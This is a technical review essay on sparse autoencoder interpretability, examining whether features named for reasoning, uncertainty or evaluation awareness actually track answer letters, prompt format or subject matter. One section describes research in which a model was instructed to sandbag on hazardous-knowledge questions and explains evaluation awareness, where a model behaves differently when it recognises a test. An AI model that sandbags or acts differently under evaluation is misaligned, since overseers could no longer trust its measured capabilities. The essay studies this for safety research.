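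Ma and colleagues put 248 features from the main settings through this procedure, and Gemini classified none of them as a genuine reasoning feature. Its confidence was high in 236 cases. (An appendix on how quickly the search ended covers only 153 features, a difference the paper doesn't explain.) A further 117 features from Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 gave the same result.

Some of the counterexamples are convincing. Feature 4010 in Gemma-3-4B was most active on the "I" in "First, I need to", and was equally active whether the narrator needed to wipe a table or solve a problem. It was barely active on a paraphrase containing a correct calculation of how many stamps a girl had left. Feature 13118 responded to words such as "separately" and "individually", whether the text was about breaking a calculation into parts or wrapping plates for a house move.

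Others are open to dispute. In one text counted as free of reasoning, the narrator works out which board of a bookshelf goes at the bottom by looking for pre-drilled holes. Many people would call that reasoning. In another case, the original passage contained a plan for answering a question about the ethics of AI, while the paraphrase only stated that the risks are greatest in data collection. Without the plan, a feature for planning should have been inactive.

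The choice of passages may also have favoured stock phrases. Ma and colleagues limited every text to 64 tokens. In a long piece of reasoning, that may cover little more than the opening, which tends to restate the task and outline a plan. Features for later steps, such as noticing a mistake, would then have been less likely to enter the list.

Ma and colleagues also ran a small steering test on Gemma-3-12B, raising the activation of three top-ranked features. Accuracy on a maths competition stayed the same for one feature and fell for the other two. Accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell for all three, in one case from 37.9% to 13.6%. They give these results little weight, because inserting certain words can also change accuracy, whatever the feature represents.

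### Are the criteria too strict?

A feature can fail these tests and still contain information about reasoning. For example, a feature's activation might usually be 5 when "wait" appears, but 10 when "wait" introduces a change of plan. Inserting "wait" into web text would activate the feature, so it would count as token-driven, even though the difference between 5 and 10 indicates the kind of behaviour researchers are looking for. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out such mixed features.

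The measurements don't rule out features that respond to more than the inserted words. In the setting with the most context-dependent features, inserting words raised the average activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on real reasoning, but raised the median only from 26 to 69, less than half of the 144 on real reasoning. A few very active features may dominate the averages, so inserted words don't necessarily reproduce the typical response.

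Reasoning could also be spread over many features. Suppose each of ten features responds to a different way of changing a plan. Rewording a passage would deactivate one feature and activate another, so each would fail the third criterion, even though the ten together tracked the behaviour well. Ma and colleagues tested features one at a time, and they state that their results don't exclude this possibility. But it doesn't justify the usual practice of naming single features. A claim about a group of features has to be tested on the group, because ten features that detect ten stock phrases would also separate reasoning from web text.

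The procedure is also strict with imperfect features, since Gemini had up to 50 attempts at each kind of counterexample and needed only three successes. No feature passed, so the results don't show whether the procedure would accept a genuine one.

The best evidence that features can track behaviour, rather than just topic or wording, comes from SAEs trained on longer stretches of text. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the average activation of chunks of 32 to 512 tokens and compared them with SAEs trained on single tokens. They looked for one feature for each of five patterns of reasoning, including planning and backtracking (revising a choice after hitting an obstacle). They fixed the features and their activation thresholds before testing them on new passages and two rewritten versions of each. One version kept the reasoning but removed the words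 that usually signal it. The other kept signal words and the topic but removed the reasoning.

The chunk-level SAE's backtracking feature still detected 66% of the passages once the signal words were gone, while the features from two token-level SAEs detected less than 5%. So an SAE feature can detect a kind of reasoning even when the wording changes, and the failures in token-level SAEs may be partly due to how researchers train them.

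This test was easier for the chunk-level SAE in one respect. Wang and colleagues chose some of the signal words by looking at which tokens activated the two token-level SAEs, then removed those words from one version and kept them in the other. They didn't select words that might activate the chunk-level features in the same way. The chunk-level feature for backtracking may therefore depend on other vocabulary that remained after the rewriting. A language model also wrote all the passages, which could have given them a common style.

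A language model judged 1,000 randomly sampled features from each dictionary, using ten passages on which each feature was active. In one token-level SAE, 17.2% of the features had a consistent meaning that no simple rule about words or formatting could explain, compared with 34.8% in the best chunk-level SAE. The other features in the chunk-level SAE, about two thirds, either followed surface details or had no clear pattern.

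### What carries over from words to subjects

The texts that Ma and colleagues compared differed in subject matter, although they didn't set out to study it. One of their two reasoning collections consists of maths problems, while the control texts come from all over the web. A feature for mathematical notation would separate these groups just as well as a feature for the word "wait". The features that Gemini examined included one for the vocabulary of school word problems, such as "birds" and "eggs", and another for mixed terms including "cube" and "rectangle".

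The second reasoning collection covers a wide range of topics. In the Gemma 3 models, the top-100 lists for this collection and for the maths problems shared only 11 to 32 features. If most of the candidates had followed reasoning in general, the overlap should have been much larger. Differences in style between the two collections could explain some of the gap, so the overlap doesn't cleanly measure the effect of subject matter.

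The calculation at the start of this section applies to both words and subjects, and the theorem partly applies to subjects too. If a model represents "this is about law" along one stable direction, an SAE can easily keep that direction, for the same reason it can easily keep the direction for a word.

*Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (Girrbach and Akata, 2025) gives a separate reason to expect subject features. A topic model is a statistical method that describes each document as a mixture of a few themes. The paper derives the SAE training objective from a topic model adapted to vectors, and concludes that features are best understood as thematic components. On that view, an SAE should produce subject features, and a feature for a behaviour would need more explanation than a feature for a subject.

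However, a subject is more complicated than a word. Law includes contracts, crimes and courts, and may occupy many directions. If so, the theorem implies that an SAE would also suppress the varied part of law and retain only its stable pieces, such as a feature for court cases or one for contract terms. A researcher could then find several narrow legal features in the ranking, none of them labelled "law". This is only an analogy for now, because nobody has shown that the theorem's effect sizes hold for subjects.

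The tests for recurring words carry over to subject matter less well than the mathematics does. Removing "wait" from a piece of reasoning can leave the logic intact, but removing the law from a law question leaves a different question, so paraphrasing has no exact counterpart for subjects. Inserting legal terms into biology questions would reveal a feature that responds to legal vocabulary, but would miss any feature that follows the subject without depending on a particular term. Nourbakhsh and colleagues instead use a statistical method, and include the question's category in their score for dependence on text content.

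Labels may not show whether a feature tracks behaviour or subject matter either. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce Anthropic's results on an open Llama model and found it difficult to tell thematically similar features apart. Legal argument is full of phrases that express doubt, so a feature for legal argument and a feature for doubt could easily receive similar labels.

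Making features depend less on particular words may make them depend more on subject matter. Wang and colleagues trained one of their SAEs to predict the average activation of a neighbouring passage in the same document. Particular words help little with this because the neighbouring passage may not contain them, but the topic usually stays the same. This SAE was the best of those compared at sorting scientific papers into eight fields, with 82.9% accuracy on papers from later years. That is useful for finding documents, but a researcher looking for a feature for uncertainty can find one that responds consistently across many wordings and is still a feature for economics.

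## How one name comes to cover unrelated features

Features for answer letters and subject matter can rank beside features for a behaviour, but they get the same name only when a researcher groups them together. Researchers commonly form these groups in four ways, and each tends to let in a different kind of unrelated feature.

| Grouping by | What goes in | What comes out | What gets in by mistake |
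|---|---|---|---|
| Label text | Written labels | Features with similar descriptions | Features whose labels are vague or share a word |
| Decoder direction | Decoder vectors | Features that add similar vectors to the reconstruction | Features with similar effects that respond to different text |
| Joint activation | Activations on many texts | Features active on the same texts | Features for the subject or format of those texts |
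| A language model's judgement | Labels and example passages | Named themes, each with a list of features | Features that fit a plausible story |

### Labels that sound alike

A researcher can group features by reading their labels and picking those that seem related, or by turning the labels into vectors with an embedding model and clustering the vectors. Neither method involves checking the labels against the activations again, so any mistake in a label carries over into the group. Vague labels are a particular problem because they resemble many others.

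In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often different features receive similar labels, which they call semantic collision. They sampled 2,000 features from one layer of Llama-3.1-8B and compared the similarity of the features' decoder directions with the similarity of their labels. By their measure, the rate at which features with distant directions had similar labels was 15.92% for the default labels on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features, 6.66% for Neuronpedia labels written by Claude, and 3.74% for labels from their own system. They trained that system to prefer labels that lead to texts on which the feature is active.

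In one example, a feature for HTML and CSS styling and another for database code both had default labels beginning "Technical terms related to". Anyone collecting features for technical language would have taken both. However, the collision rate isn't an error rate, because similar labels can sometimes be accurate for two features with distant directions. The differences between the three labelling systems are more informative than any single figure.

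A stronger labelling model can still mislabel a feature. GPT-5 described one feature as responding to third-person verbs ending in "-s". A text written from that label didn't activate the feature, but a text listing film titles containing the word "Hates" activated it strongly.

### Software testing under "evaluation awareness"

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) grouped features by hand in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. It matters for safety because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, for example by deliberately underperforming (sandbagging).

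They instructed Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to sandbag on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. To test whether SAE features could counteract the sandbagging, they picked 15 from an SAE made by the company Goodfire. Five were "related to sandbagging/deception/evaluation awareness", five concerned general truthfulness and expertise, and five were unrelated controls. They describe the groups by theme and list the labels, so they seem to have chosen the features by their labels.

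Some of the labels fit their groups well, such as "Intentional misrepresentation of true capability or value for strategic advantage" for the first group, but four others may not.

| Label | Group | What else the feature might track |
|---|---|---|
| "Testing and verification phases in software development discussions" | Sandbagging, deception or evaluation awareness | Software as a subject |
| "Technical testing procedures and methodologies" | Sandbagging, deception or evaluation awareness | Engineering or laboratory work |
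| "The assistant needs to select the most suitable option from multiple choices" | Truthfulness and expertise | The multiple-choice format |
| "Random selection probability word problems" | Unrelated | School mathematics, a common exam subject |

The first two labels are connected to evaluation awareness through the word "testing", but testing a program is different from testing a language model. Also, 542 of the 1,000 questions were about cybersecurity, so features for software testing might well be active on some of them whether or not the model recognises that it is being tested.

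The feature for choosing among options describes the task itself. Nguyen and colleagues told the model to reply with exactly three characters, a letter between two brackets, whether it was answering normally or sandbagging. They mention multiple-choice answering separately from truthfulness and expertise when they report which features restored the most accuracy, so they seem to have noticed that it was a different kind of feature. The control group has a similar weakness because its feature for probability word problems is closer to exam material than its features for pirates or glass.

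These labels alone don't prove that the groups are contaminated. A model might use the same direction for any kind of testing, including tests of the model itself. The multiple-choice format could also be one of the signs a model uses to recognise a test. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar effect with a linear probe for evaluation awareness. The probe responded to some users' ordinary maths questions as if they were tests, because the questions resembled benchmark problems.

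A researcher could check whether the two testing features activate on prompts that reveal that the model is being evaluated but don't mention software. If they don't, the first group contains three features about strategy and deception and two about engineering.

### Features with similar directions

Grouping by decoder direction avoids labels altogether. The researcher takes each feature's decoder vector and computes the cosine similarity for every pair:

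cos(i, j) = (dᵢ · dⱼ) / (||dᵢ|| ||dⱼ||)

Here dᵢ and dⱼ are the two decoder vectors. A value of 1 means they point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. A clustering algorithm then groups features with high similarity.

A decoder vector doesn't record which texts activate the feature. Suppose a model tends to answer "A" when it hesitates. The decoder direction of a hesitation feature may then include a component that makes "A" more likely, which would bring it closer to the direction of a pure answer-letter feature. The two features could end up in one cluster even though only one tracks hesitation.

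The opposite mistake is also possible, because one behaviour can correspond to many directions. Nguyen and colleagues cite work that found more than 800 steering vectors, all at right angles to one another, that each made a model write code. If SAE features behave similarly, grouping them by direction would split one behaviour across many clusters.

*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) compares several ways of measuring how similar two features are. The paper's own method represents each feature by the contexts in which it is most active, weighted by activation strength. The distance between two features is the least total movement needed to turn one weighted set of contexts into the other.

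In one experiment, researchers divided circuits of 50 features that together contribute to an output into five groups each. A language model described half the features in a group, then tried to pick out the other half from a mix that included features from other groups. For Gemma-2-2B, its accuracy was 0.52 when features were grouped by cosine similarity, 0.55 by straight-line distance between decoder vectors, 0.58 by a language model and 0.60 by a new grouping method. For GPT-2, cosine similarity and the new method both gave an accuracy of 0.69.

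The experiment puts direction-based methods at a disadvantage because these circuits cover several layers, and decoder vectors from different layers are hard to compare. It also measures only whether a group is easy to describe, so a group whose features share an exam format could score as well as one whose features share a behaviour.

Another experiment used a single layer and is closer to the problem of answer letters. Cao and colleagues recorded features at the equals sign in sums of two single-digit numbers. Some of these features depend on one of the numbers, such as those active only when the first number is 5. Volunteers who didn't know which method had produced each match clearly preferred the new method's matches. In some of the other matches, the features had little in common beyond arithmetic. A letter feature and a hesitation feature could be wrongly matched in the same way, since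 both may be active at the last token of an exam prompt for different reasons.

### Features active on the same texts

A third method groups features that tend to be active together. *Anatomy of Post-Training* applies it to a dataset of about 260,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response, to predict what a model will learn from them. For the prompts, the procedure has four steps:

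1. Record how active each feature is on each prompt, using either its highest activation or the share of tokens on which it is active.
2. Discard features that are active on fewer than 200 prompts.
3. Take a sample of 30,000 prompts, put all features on the same scale, and compress each feature's pattern of activity into a vector of 128 numbers with length 1.
4. Run k-means on these vectors. This algorithm assigns each vector to the nearest of a fixed number of centres, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats.

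The output is a set of clusters whose members are active on similar prompts. Each prompt then receives a score for each cluster:

c(i, k) = (1 / |A_k|) × Σ ρ(P(i, f)), summed over the features f in A_k

A_k is cluster k, |A_k| is the number of features in it, and P(i, f) is the activity of feature f on prompt i. The function ρ has two versions. With ρ(x) = x, the score is the average activity of the cluster's features. With ρ(x) = 1 for x above zero and 0 otherwise, the score is the share of the cluster's features that are active on the prompt.

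Two features can be active on the same prompts because they track the same behaviour, or because one tracks a behaviour and the other tracks a subject where that behaviour is common. Suppose 200 of 1,000 prompts are about law. A legal feature is active on exactly those 200, and a feature for hedging phrases is active on 150 of those and 50 others. The correlation between the two features is about 0.69, which could easily put them in one cluster. If hedging were equally common in every subject, the correlation would be zero. The cluster therefore depends on the collection of texts as well as on the features. In a collection of exam questions, it may also include features for the layout of options.

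K-means also assigns every feature to some cluster, even one that fits nowhere. A second procedure in *Anatomy of Post-Training* is more selective. It measures how much information one feature's being active on a text gives about whether another is active, and keeps only the strongest 1% of these links. It then finds densely linked communities and drops any with fewer than four features, which left 814 clusters. But this removes only weak links, so a legal feature and a hedging feature can stay linked if their link is strong.

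One of the 814 clusters concerns a subject, Judaism and Christianity. That suits the project's purpose, because preference data can reward a subject as well as a behaviour. Predictions based on these clusters closely matched the changes after training, with an R² of 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit. This result doesn't confirm the clusters' names, because a mixed cluster could also give good predictions if its members changed together.

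### Asking a language model to sort

In the fourth method, a language model does the grouping. Yan, Yu and colleagues used this method in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) to study a model learning to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate and fight over territory. They fed the game transcripts to Gemma 3 and extracted features with an SAE that has about 262,000 of them. They then looked for features whose activity rose or fell during training.

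A language model labelled these candidates and rated each from 1 to 5 for how much it revealed about the agent's behaviour. Yan and colleagues discarded features rated below 3, then prompted a language model to sort the rest into four to eight themes, keep rising and falling features apart, and name and describe each theme.

The rating scale gives the lowest score to features for formatting or punctuation. On exam data, this filter would probably remove an answer-letter feature with an accurate label, but it would keep one mislabelled as "expressing doubt". Separating rising features from falling ones wouldn't remove the mislabelled feature either, because a confound can rise together with the behaviour.

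The example answer in the sorting prompt puts a word-based feature under a behavioural name. Its theme, "Alliance-Building Language", includes a feature for the words "our", "my" and "your". These words often accompany offers of alliance in diplomatic messages, but they are just as natural in threats. Another of the project's groups, "Spheres of Sovereignty", is also defined by possessive language, used there to claim territory.

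For a later experiment, Yan and colleagues drew three random passages for each of several groups. All three for "Game-Theoretic Reasoning" begin by greeting another country, as in "Greetings, Austria." This may be a coincidence, since the game is full of diplomatic letters, but a group that included a feature for greetings would also produce such passages.

The groups did carry information. Yan and colleagues showed language-model judges one excerpt from early in training and one from late in training, and asked which was which. Descriptions of 26 of the 29 groups significantly improved the judges' accuracy, compared with 9 of 20 descriptions of single features. In a smaller test with people, 7 of 12 group descriptions improved accuracy and 5 reduced it. But a group that mixes several things can also help with this task if they all change during training.

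One group of four features, linked to Napoleon, empire and royal titles, has better support for its name. These features became more active as training went on. Yan and colleagues also counted related keywords in the agent's messages, and the counts closely followed the features' activity. The keyword counts are useful evidence because they don't depend on the activations.

### What agreement between annotators can establish

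A researcher may ask several people to name or sort the same items independently and then measure how well they agree. The usual statistic for two annotators is Cohen's κ:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which they agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance. In *Illusory Pattern Perception* (2026), human annotators reached a κ of 0.79. If chance agreement were 50%, they would have agreed on about 90% of the items, which is high by the usual standards.

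Agreement of this kind shows that people apply a name consistently. But if two annotators read the same ten law exam passages, all full of hedging phrases, both may write "uncertainty" for a feature that tracks law. To tell the two explanations apart, they would need passages such as confident legal writing and hesitant writing about biology.

In the Diplomacy project, three language models judged the same pairs of excerpts and agreed much more when they were given a description. Their Fleiss' κ, which measures agreement among more than two raters, was 0.04 without a description and 0.61 with one. When all three agreed, they were right 97% of the time, so the descriptions were useful for recognising the stage of training. They could have been just as useful if the group had been given the wrong name, as long as the judges could recognise the pattern.

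### Two letter features in a group of ten

Even a few unrelated features can account for most of a group's result. Imagine a group of ten features named "uncertainty", of which eight follow hesitation and two follow the answer letter. When a researcher compares hesitant answers with confident ones, the average activation of each hesitation feature is 0.05 higher in the hesitant group, and that of each letter feature is 1.0 higher. With ρ(x) = x, the group's score rises by

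(8 × 0.05 + 2 × 1.0) / 10 = 0.24

The letter features contribute 2.0 of the total 2.4, or 83%, although they make up a fifth of the group. If the eight hesitation features didn't change, the score would still rise by 0.20.

The other version of ρ counts how often features are active. Suppose each hesitation feature is active 10 percentage points more often on hesitant answers than on confident ones, and each letter feature 30 points more often. The score then rises by 14 points, and the letter features contribute 6 of those points, or 43%.

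A third option is to divide each feature's change by that feature's standard deviation, as *Anatomy of Post-Training* does when it scores differences between responses. If all ten features rise by half a standard deviation, the two letter features contribute 20% of the total.

| Score | Rise in each hesitation feature | Rise in each letter feature | Rise in the group's score | Share due to letters |
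|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.24 | 83% |
| How often features are active | 10 points | 30 points | 14 points | 43% |
| Standardised activation | 0.5 SD | 0.5 SD | 0.5 SD | 20% |

Counting and standardising limit the influence of features with large activations, but they leave the letter features in the group. Standardising can increase their share if they vary little within the dataset and differ sharply between the two kinds of answer. The median rise in activation would be 0.05, which describes a typical member of this group well. If half the group were letter features, the median would be 0.525 and would no longer describe a typical member.

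## Measuring how far a feature depends on letter, format and topic

To remove the two letter features from that group of ten, a researcher needs a way to recognise them without relying on their labels. Nourbakhsh and colleagues developed one for their audit of SAE features and multiple-choice errors. They scored each feature separately on how much its activation depends on the correct answer letter, the prompt template, the order of the options and the content of the text. They then rejected any feature that scored high on even one of these compared with other features.

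### Varying each question

The audit starts from 22,544 questions in eight datasets. Each question appears in three templates, which label the options "A.", "(A)" or "A:" and end with different cues, such as "Answer:" or "The correct option is". The options appear in their original order and in three permutations. The model gives only a letter, reasons before giving one, or gives one and then explains.

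Nourbakhsh and colleagues ran all this on two of Google's open models, Gemma 3 1B and 4B, which made 1,472,694 prompts. (Combining everything would give 1.62 million, but a question with two options has only two orders, which probably explains most of the gap.)

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes the open collection that the SAEs come from. The audit uses eight SAEs, with dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features at two layers of each model. It reads activations in six places: the last prompt token, the question, the block of options, the model's written reasoning, the text of the correct option and the text of the strongest wrong option. Nourbakhsh and colleagues call the last two "oracle" positions because a researcher needs the answer key to find them.

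A setting is a combination of one dataset, one SAE, one way of responding and one place in the prompt. In each setting, the audit calculates the four scores for every feature that is active on at least 20 of that setting's prompts.

### Four scores from one formula

The scores rely on η² (eta squared), which is the share of the variation in a number that a grouping accounts for:

η² = Σ_c n_c(ā_c − ā)² / Σ_i (a_i − ā)²

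Here a_i is the feature's activation on prompt i, and ā is its average over all prompts. Group c has n_c prompts and an average activation of ā_c. η² is 1 if activation varies between groups but not within them, and 0 if all the groups have the same average.

| Score | Average subtracted first | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Letter | Over the orders of one question in one template | η² of the remainder, grouped by gold letter |
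| Template | Over the templates of one question in one order | η² of the remainder, grouped by template |
| Permutation | None | 1 − η², grouped by question and template |
| Text | None | The strongest association with any property of the text |

Subtracting an average removes whatever stays the same across the versions of a question. For the letter score, this removes the subject, difficulty and template, leaving only the changes that come with reordering the options. The permutation score is the share of a feature's total variation made up of these changes, whether or not they follow the gold letter.

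The text score covers the length of the text, the number of options, the similarity between the answer texts and up to eight components that summarise which words a text uses. For MMLU and CommonSenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, it also covers the question's category. The score is the largest value across these properties, measured by absolute correlation for numerical properties and η² for categories.

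### Two toy features

An example test set contains one biology question and one law question in the same template, each written in four orders so that the correct option appears once at A, B, C and D. One feature has the value 1 when the correct option is at A and 0 otherwise. Another has the value 1 on the biology question and 0 on the law question.

| Question | Gold letter | Gold-letter-A feature | Biology feature |
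|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | A | 1 | 1 |
| Biology | B, C, D | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Law | A | 1 | 0 |
| Law | B, C, D | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The gold-letter-A feature averages 0.25 on each question. Subtracting this leaves 0.75 when the gold letter is A and −0.25 in the other three orders. The groups for the letter score are the four gold letters, with two prompts each, and their averages are also 0.75 and −0.25. The overall average of the remainders is 0, so

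η² = (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) = 1.5 / 1.5 = 1

The text score uses the original activations. When these are grouped by subject, both group averages equal the overall average of 0.25, so the numerator and the score are zero.

The biology feature averages 1 on the biology question and 0 on the law question. Subtracting these averages leaves zero everywhere. The formula then gives 0/0, which it makes sense to count as a letter score of 0. For the text score, the subject averages are 1 and 0 and the overall average is 0.5:

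η² = (4 × 0.5² + 4 × 0.5²) / (8 × 0.5²) = 2 / 2 = 1

The permutation score is 0 for the biology feature and 1 for the gold-letter-A feature, because all of the latter's variation is between different answer orders of the same question. This example is artificially clean, but it shows why an audit needs both kinds of score.

### Percentiles and the cut-off

Real scores are much less clear-cut, and a letter score such as 0.03 is hard to interpret on its own. Nourbakhsh and colleagues therefore convert each score to a percentile among the features tested in the same setting. A letter percentile of 0.90 means that the feature depends on the gold letter more strongly than 90% of those features do.

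A feature's artifact score is the largest of its four percentiles:

artifact score = max(q_letter, q_template, q_permutation, q_text)

A feature fails if its highest confound score is above 0.80. Nourbakhsh and colleagues use the maximum because they consider a strong link to any one confound enough to reject a feature. If they averaged the scores, a feature that tracks only the answer letter could pass because its other scores are low. They state that the result is relative and is not the probability that a feature is contaminated.

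### Predicting errors

Before selecting features, Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested whether SAE activations predict errors. They trained classifiers on up to 1,000 features per setting, using about 60% of the questions, and tested them on a separate 20%. At the last prompt token, the classifiers separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.715.

| Dataset | Options | Accuracy, 1B and 4B | AUROC, last prompt token | AUROC, question |
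|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonSenseQA | 5 | 44%, 66% | 0.652 | 0.539 |
| TruthfulQA | 2–13 | 21%, 50% | 0.722 | 0.622 |
| HaluEval QA | 2 | 88%, 91% | 0.865 | 0.582 |
| Wiki-FACTOR | 4 | 45%, 50% | 0.642 | 0.493 |
| Med-HALT | 4 | 6%, 12% | 0.809 | 0.591 |
| MMLU | 4 | 42%, 60% | 0.665 | 0.574 |
| SciQ | 4 | 71%, 88% | 0.735 | 0.555 |
| FEVER | 3 | 34%, 53% | 0.630 | 0.595 |

The classifiers did slightly better at separating low margins from high ones, and confident errors from confident correct answers (0.739 for both). They did slightly worse at separating wrong answers from right ones when the margin was low (0.706). Most errors were confident. Averaged across datasets, the 1B model gave a wrong letter a probability of at least 0.70 on 52% of all prompts, and the 4B model did so on 39%.

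The classifiers predicted errors only slightly better than chance from activations in the question itself, with an average AUROC of 0.569. Those activations don't depend on the order of the options, so whatever predicts errors there must come from the question's subject, wording or difficulty. These can also contribute to the AUROC of 0.715 at the last token, just as Bulut's probe apparently succeeded by learning which maths problems were hard.

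The task in FEVER is to decide whether a claim is supported, refuted or impossible to judge, so every question has the same three options. When the classifiers read activations from the text of the correct option, their AUROC on FEVER was 0.910, the highest for any dataset at that position. This is probably because the text reveals the right verdict. If a model chooses "supported" too often, a classifier can predict many of its errors just by detecting that the correct option is "refuted".

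### From 81,304 candidates to 55

To find individual features, Nourbakhsh and colleagues trained another set of classifiers and regressions in each setting and kept up to 100 features from each, ranked by the size of their coefficients. A feature at rank r receives a weight of

Q / log₂(r + 1)

where Q measures how well the classifier or regression predicts on the validation questions. For a classifier, Q is twice the amount by which its AUROC exceeds 0.5. With an AUROC of 0.75, the top feature gets 0.5 and the third gets 0.25.

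They then combined the evidence for each feature across datasets, response modes and places in the prompt. Leaving aside the oracle positions, this produced 81,304 candidates, each a particular feature in a particular SAE. To remain eligible, a candidate had to meet five conditions:

- its artifact score is at most 0.80 in every setting that contributes evidence;
- it is active on fewer than 95% of prompts in each of those settings;
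- it is active on at least 100 prompts in one of them;
- its evidence comes from at least two datasets;
- its coefficients mostly have the same sign.

Only 2,205 candidates, or 2.7%, met all five. The oracle positions gave a similar result, with 1,100 of 48,888 remaining.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues ranked the eligible candidate features by strength of evidence, with a penalty for artifact risk, and kept the top 300. They narrowed these to 55 by checking whether each feature's decoder direction pushes towards the correct letter or the strongest wrong one.

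Even then, 26 of the 55 carried an artifact or semantic tag. A feature can get a tag for an artifact score of 0.70 or more, a description that suggests a topic or a formatting pattern, or frequent activation across the data. A tag doesn't prove contamination, but it means about half of the most carefully screened features in the audit could still have a simpler explanation than error or uncertainty.

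### What happened to HalluSAE

Nourbakhsh and colleagues put the features from their adapted version of HalluSAE through the same screen. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, designed the original method to detect false statements in a model's answers to open questions. Their method looks for the layers where true and false answers begin to diverge, then scores each feature there by how much it favours a wrong answer over the correct one:

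C = s × d · (u_wrong − u_correct)

Here s is the feature's activation, d is its decoder direction, and each u is the vector the model uses to calculate the logit of the corresponding answer's token. A classifier uses the 100 features with the largest scores. On Gemma 2 9B, it separated false answers from true ones with an AUROC of 0.93 on questions like those used for training and 0.80 on a different set of trivia questions.

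In the original method, the two tokens are pieces of an answer, such as a name or a year. In the multiple-choice version, they are answer letters, so some of the letter dependence the audit found may come from this change. Nourbakhsh and colleagues also chose the layers themselves and skipped the step that locates them, so their result applies only to the adapted method.

The adapted classifiers used 711 different features, none of which was among the 300 that the audit had shortlisted. Some features were used in several settings, so there were 3,020 cases of a feature being used in a setting. In 98.9% of these cases, the feature failed because its artifact score was above 0.80. Of the 711 features, 679 (95.5%) failed in every setting where a classifier used them, 23 failed in some settings and passed in others, and nine passed in every setting.

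The features were still good predictors, with an average AUROC of 0.775 on the test questions, but classifiers built from 100 randomly chosen active features reached 0.761. Information about errors seems to be spread so widely through the dictionary that we can learn little about particular features from how well they predict errors. When Nourbakhsh and colleagues changed the activations of HalluSAE features, the margin moved far more than when they changed the screened features, but they did not detect a higher rate of corrected answers.

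### How many features would fail anyway?

The 95.5% figure needs a baseline, which the audit doesn't provide. The rest of this assessment is analysis based on the formulas, not findings from the audit.

Percentiles guarantee failures. In any setting, about a fifth of the features are above 0.80 on the letter score, even if the SAE has no letter features at all, and the same is true of the other three scores. If the four scores were independent, the share of features that failed at least one would be

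1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 59%

Between 20% and 80% of the features tested in a setting fail, regardless of how contaminated the dictionary is. The share is 20% if the same features rank at the top on all four scores, and 80% if no feature ranks at the top on more than one.

The right comparison for 59% is 98.9%, since both describe a feature in one setting. The 95.5% is stricter because it counts only features that fail in every setting where they were selected. If scores and settings were independent, a feature selected in four settings would fail in all four only about 12% of the time. HalluSAE's features therefore fail much more often than chance would predict, and more often than the 80% maximum for a whole setting.

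The same arithmetic applies to the audit's own candidates, which had to pass in every setting that contributed evidence.

| Settings with evidence | Share passing if all scores are independent |
|---|---|
| 1 | 41% |
| 2 | 17% |
| 4 | 2.8% |
| 8 | 0.08% |

The actual share was 2.7%, after the other four conditions had also removed some candidates. Scores for the same feature in different settings are surely related, so we can't use this calculation to estimate how many of the rejected features were contaminated. But it does show that the rule is more likely to reject features that predict errors in many settings, which researchers would most like to find, because each additional setting is another chance to fail.

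The 300 shortlisted features had an average artifact score of 0.712, which is close to the 0.80 cut-off but not worrying in itself. A feature with evidence from just two settings has eight percentiles, and the largest of eight independent percentiles that are all below 0.80 would average 0.71.

### Why frequent features fail more often

HalluSAE's features were also active far more often than the screened features they were compared with. In Nourbakhsh and colleagues' comparison sample, the median HalluSAE feature was active on 58% of prompts, and the median screened feature on 0.13%.

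A feature that follows the gold letter perfectly on 1% of the questions and is inactive on the rest has a letter score of only 0.01. The score is low because the letter does not predict which questions activate the feature, and those differences between questions account for the other 99% of the variation.

A feature that follows the letter perfectly on 58% of the questions scores 0.58. In a dictionary where most features are rarely active, a frequently active one can reach the top percentiles even if it depends only modestly on the letter. To separate the effect of activation frequency from that of letter dependence, a researcher would need the failure rate of randomly chosen features that are active as often as the ones being tested.

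Frequent features aren't necessarily faults in the SAE. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studied features that are active on more than 10% of tokens, mostly in Gemma 2 2B. A new SAE trained on the model's activations with these features' directions removed learned almost no frequent features, so the original ones must reflect something in the model.

Sun and colleagues found that some features near the end of the model raise or lower the logits of many tokens with the same first letter, including one for C and one for D, each active on 14% of tokens. Features like these could easily affect answer letters in exam prompts. But they also found a pair of features whose activity closely tracked how uncertain the model was about the next token. A frequent feature that fails the audit could therefore carry information about uncertainty.

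The SAEs in the audit may have fewer features of this kind. McDougall and colleagues penalised frequent activation during training, and report that a strong penalty can eliminate features active on more than 10% of tokens in ordinary text. If that holds for the SAEs in the audit, features active on 58% of exam prompts must respond to something that exam prompts share and ordinary text mostly lacks. The cue for a one-letter answer is an obvious candidate.

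### The gold letter is not the model's answer

The letter score groups prompts by the correct letter, but a feature near the end of the prompt may instead depend on the letter the model is about to give. The two letters differ only when the model answers incorrectly.

A model might know the answer to one question and always answer "A" to another, whatever the order of the options. One feature might be active whenever the model answers "A", and a second feature whenever the model is wrong.

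| Question | Feature | Gold A | Gold B | Gold C | Gold D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Answers "A" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Known | Is wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Not known | Answers "A" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Not known | Is wrong | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

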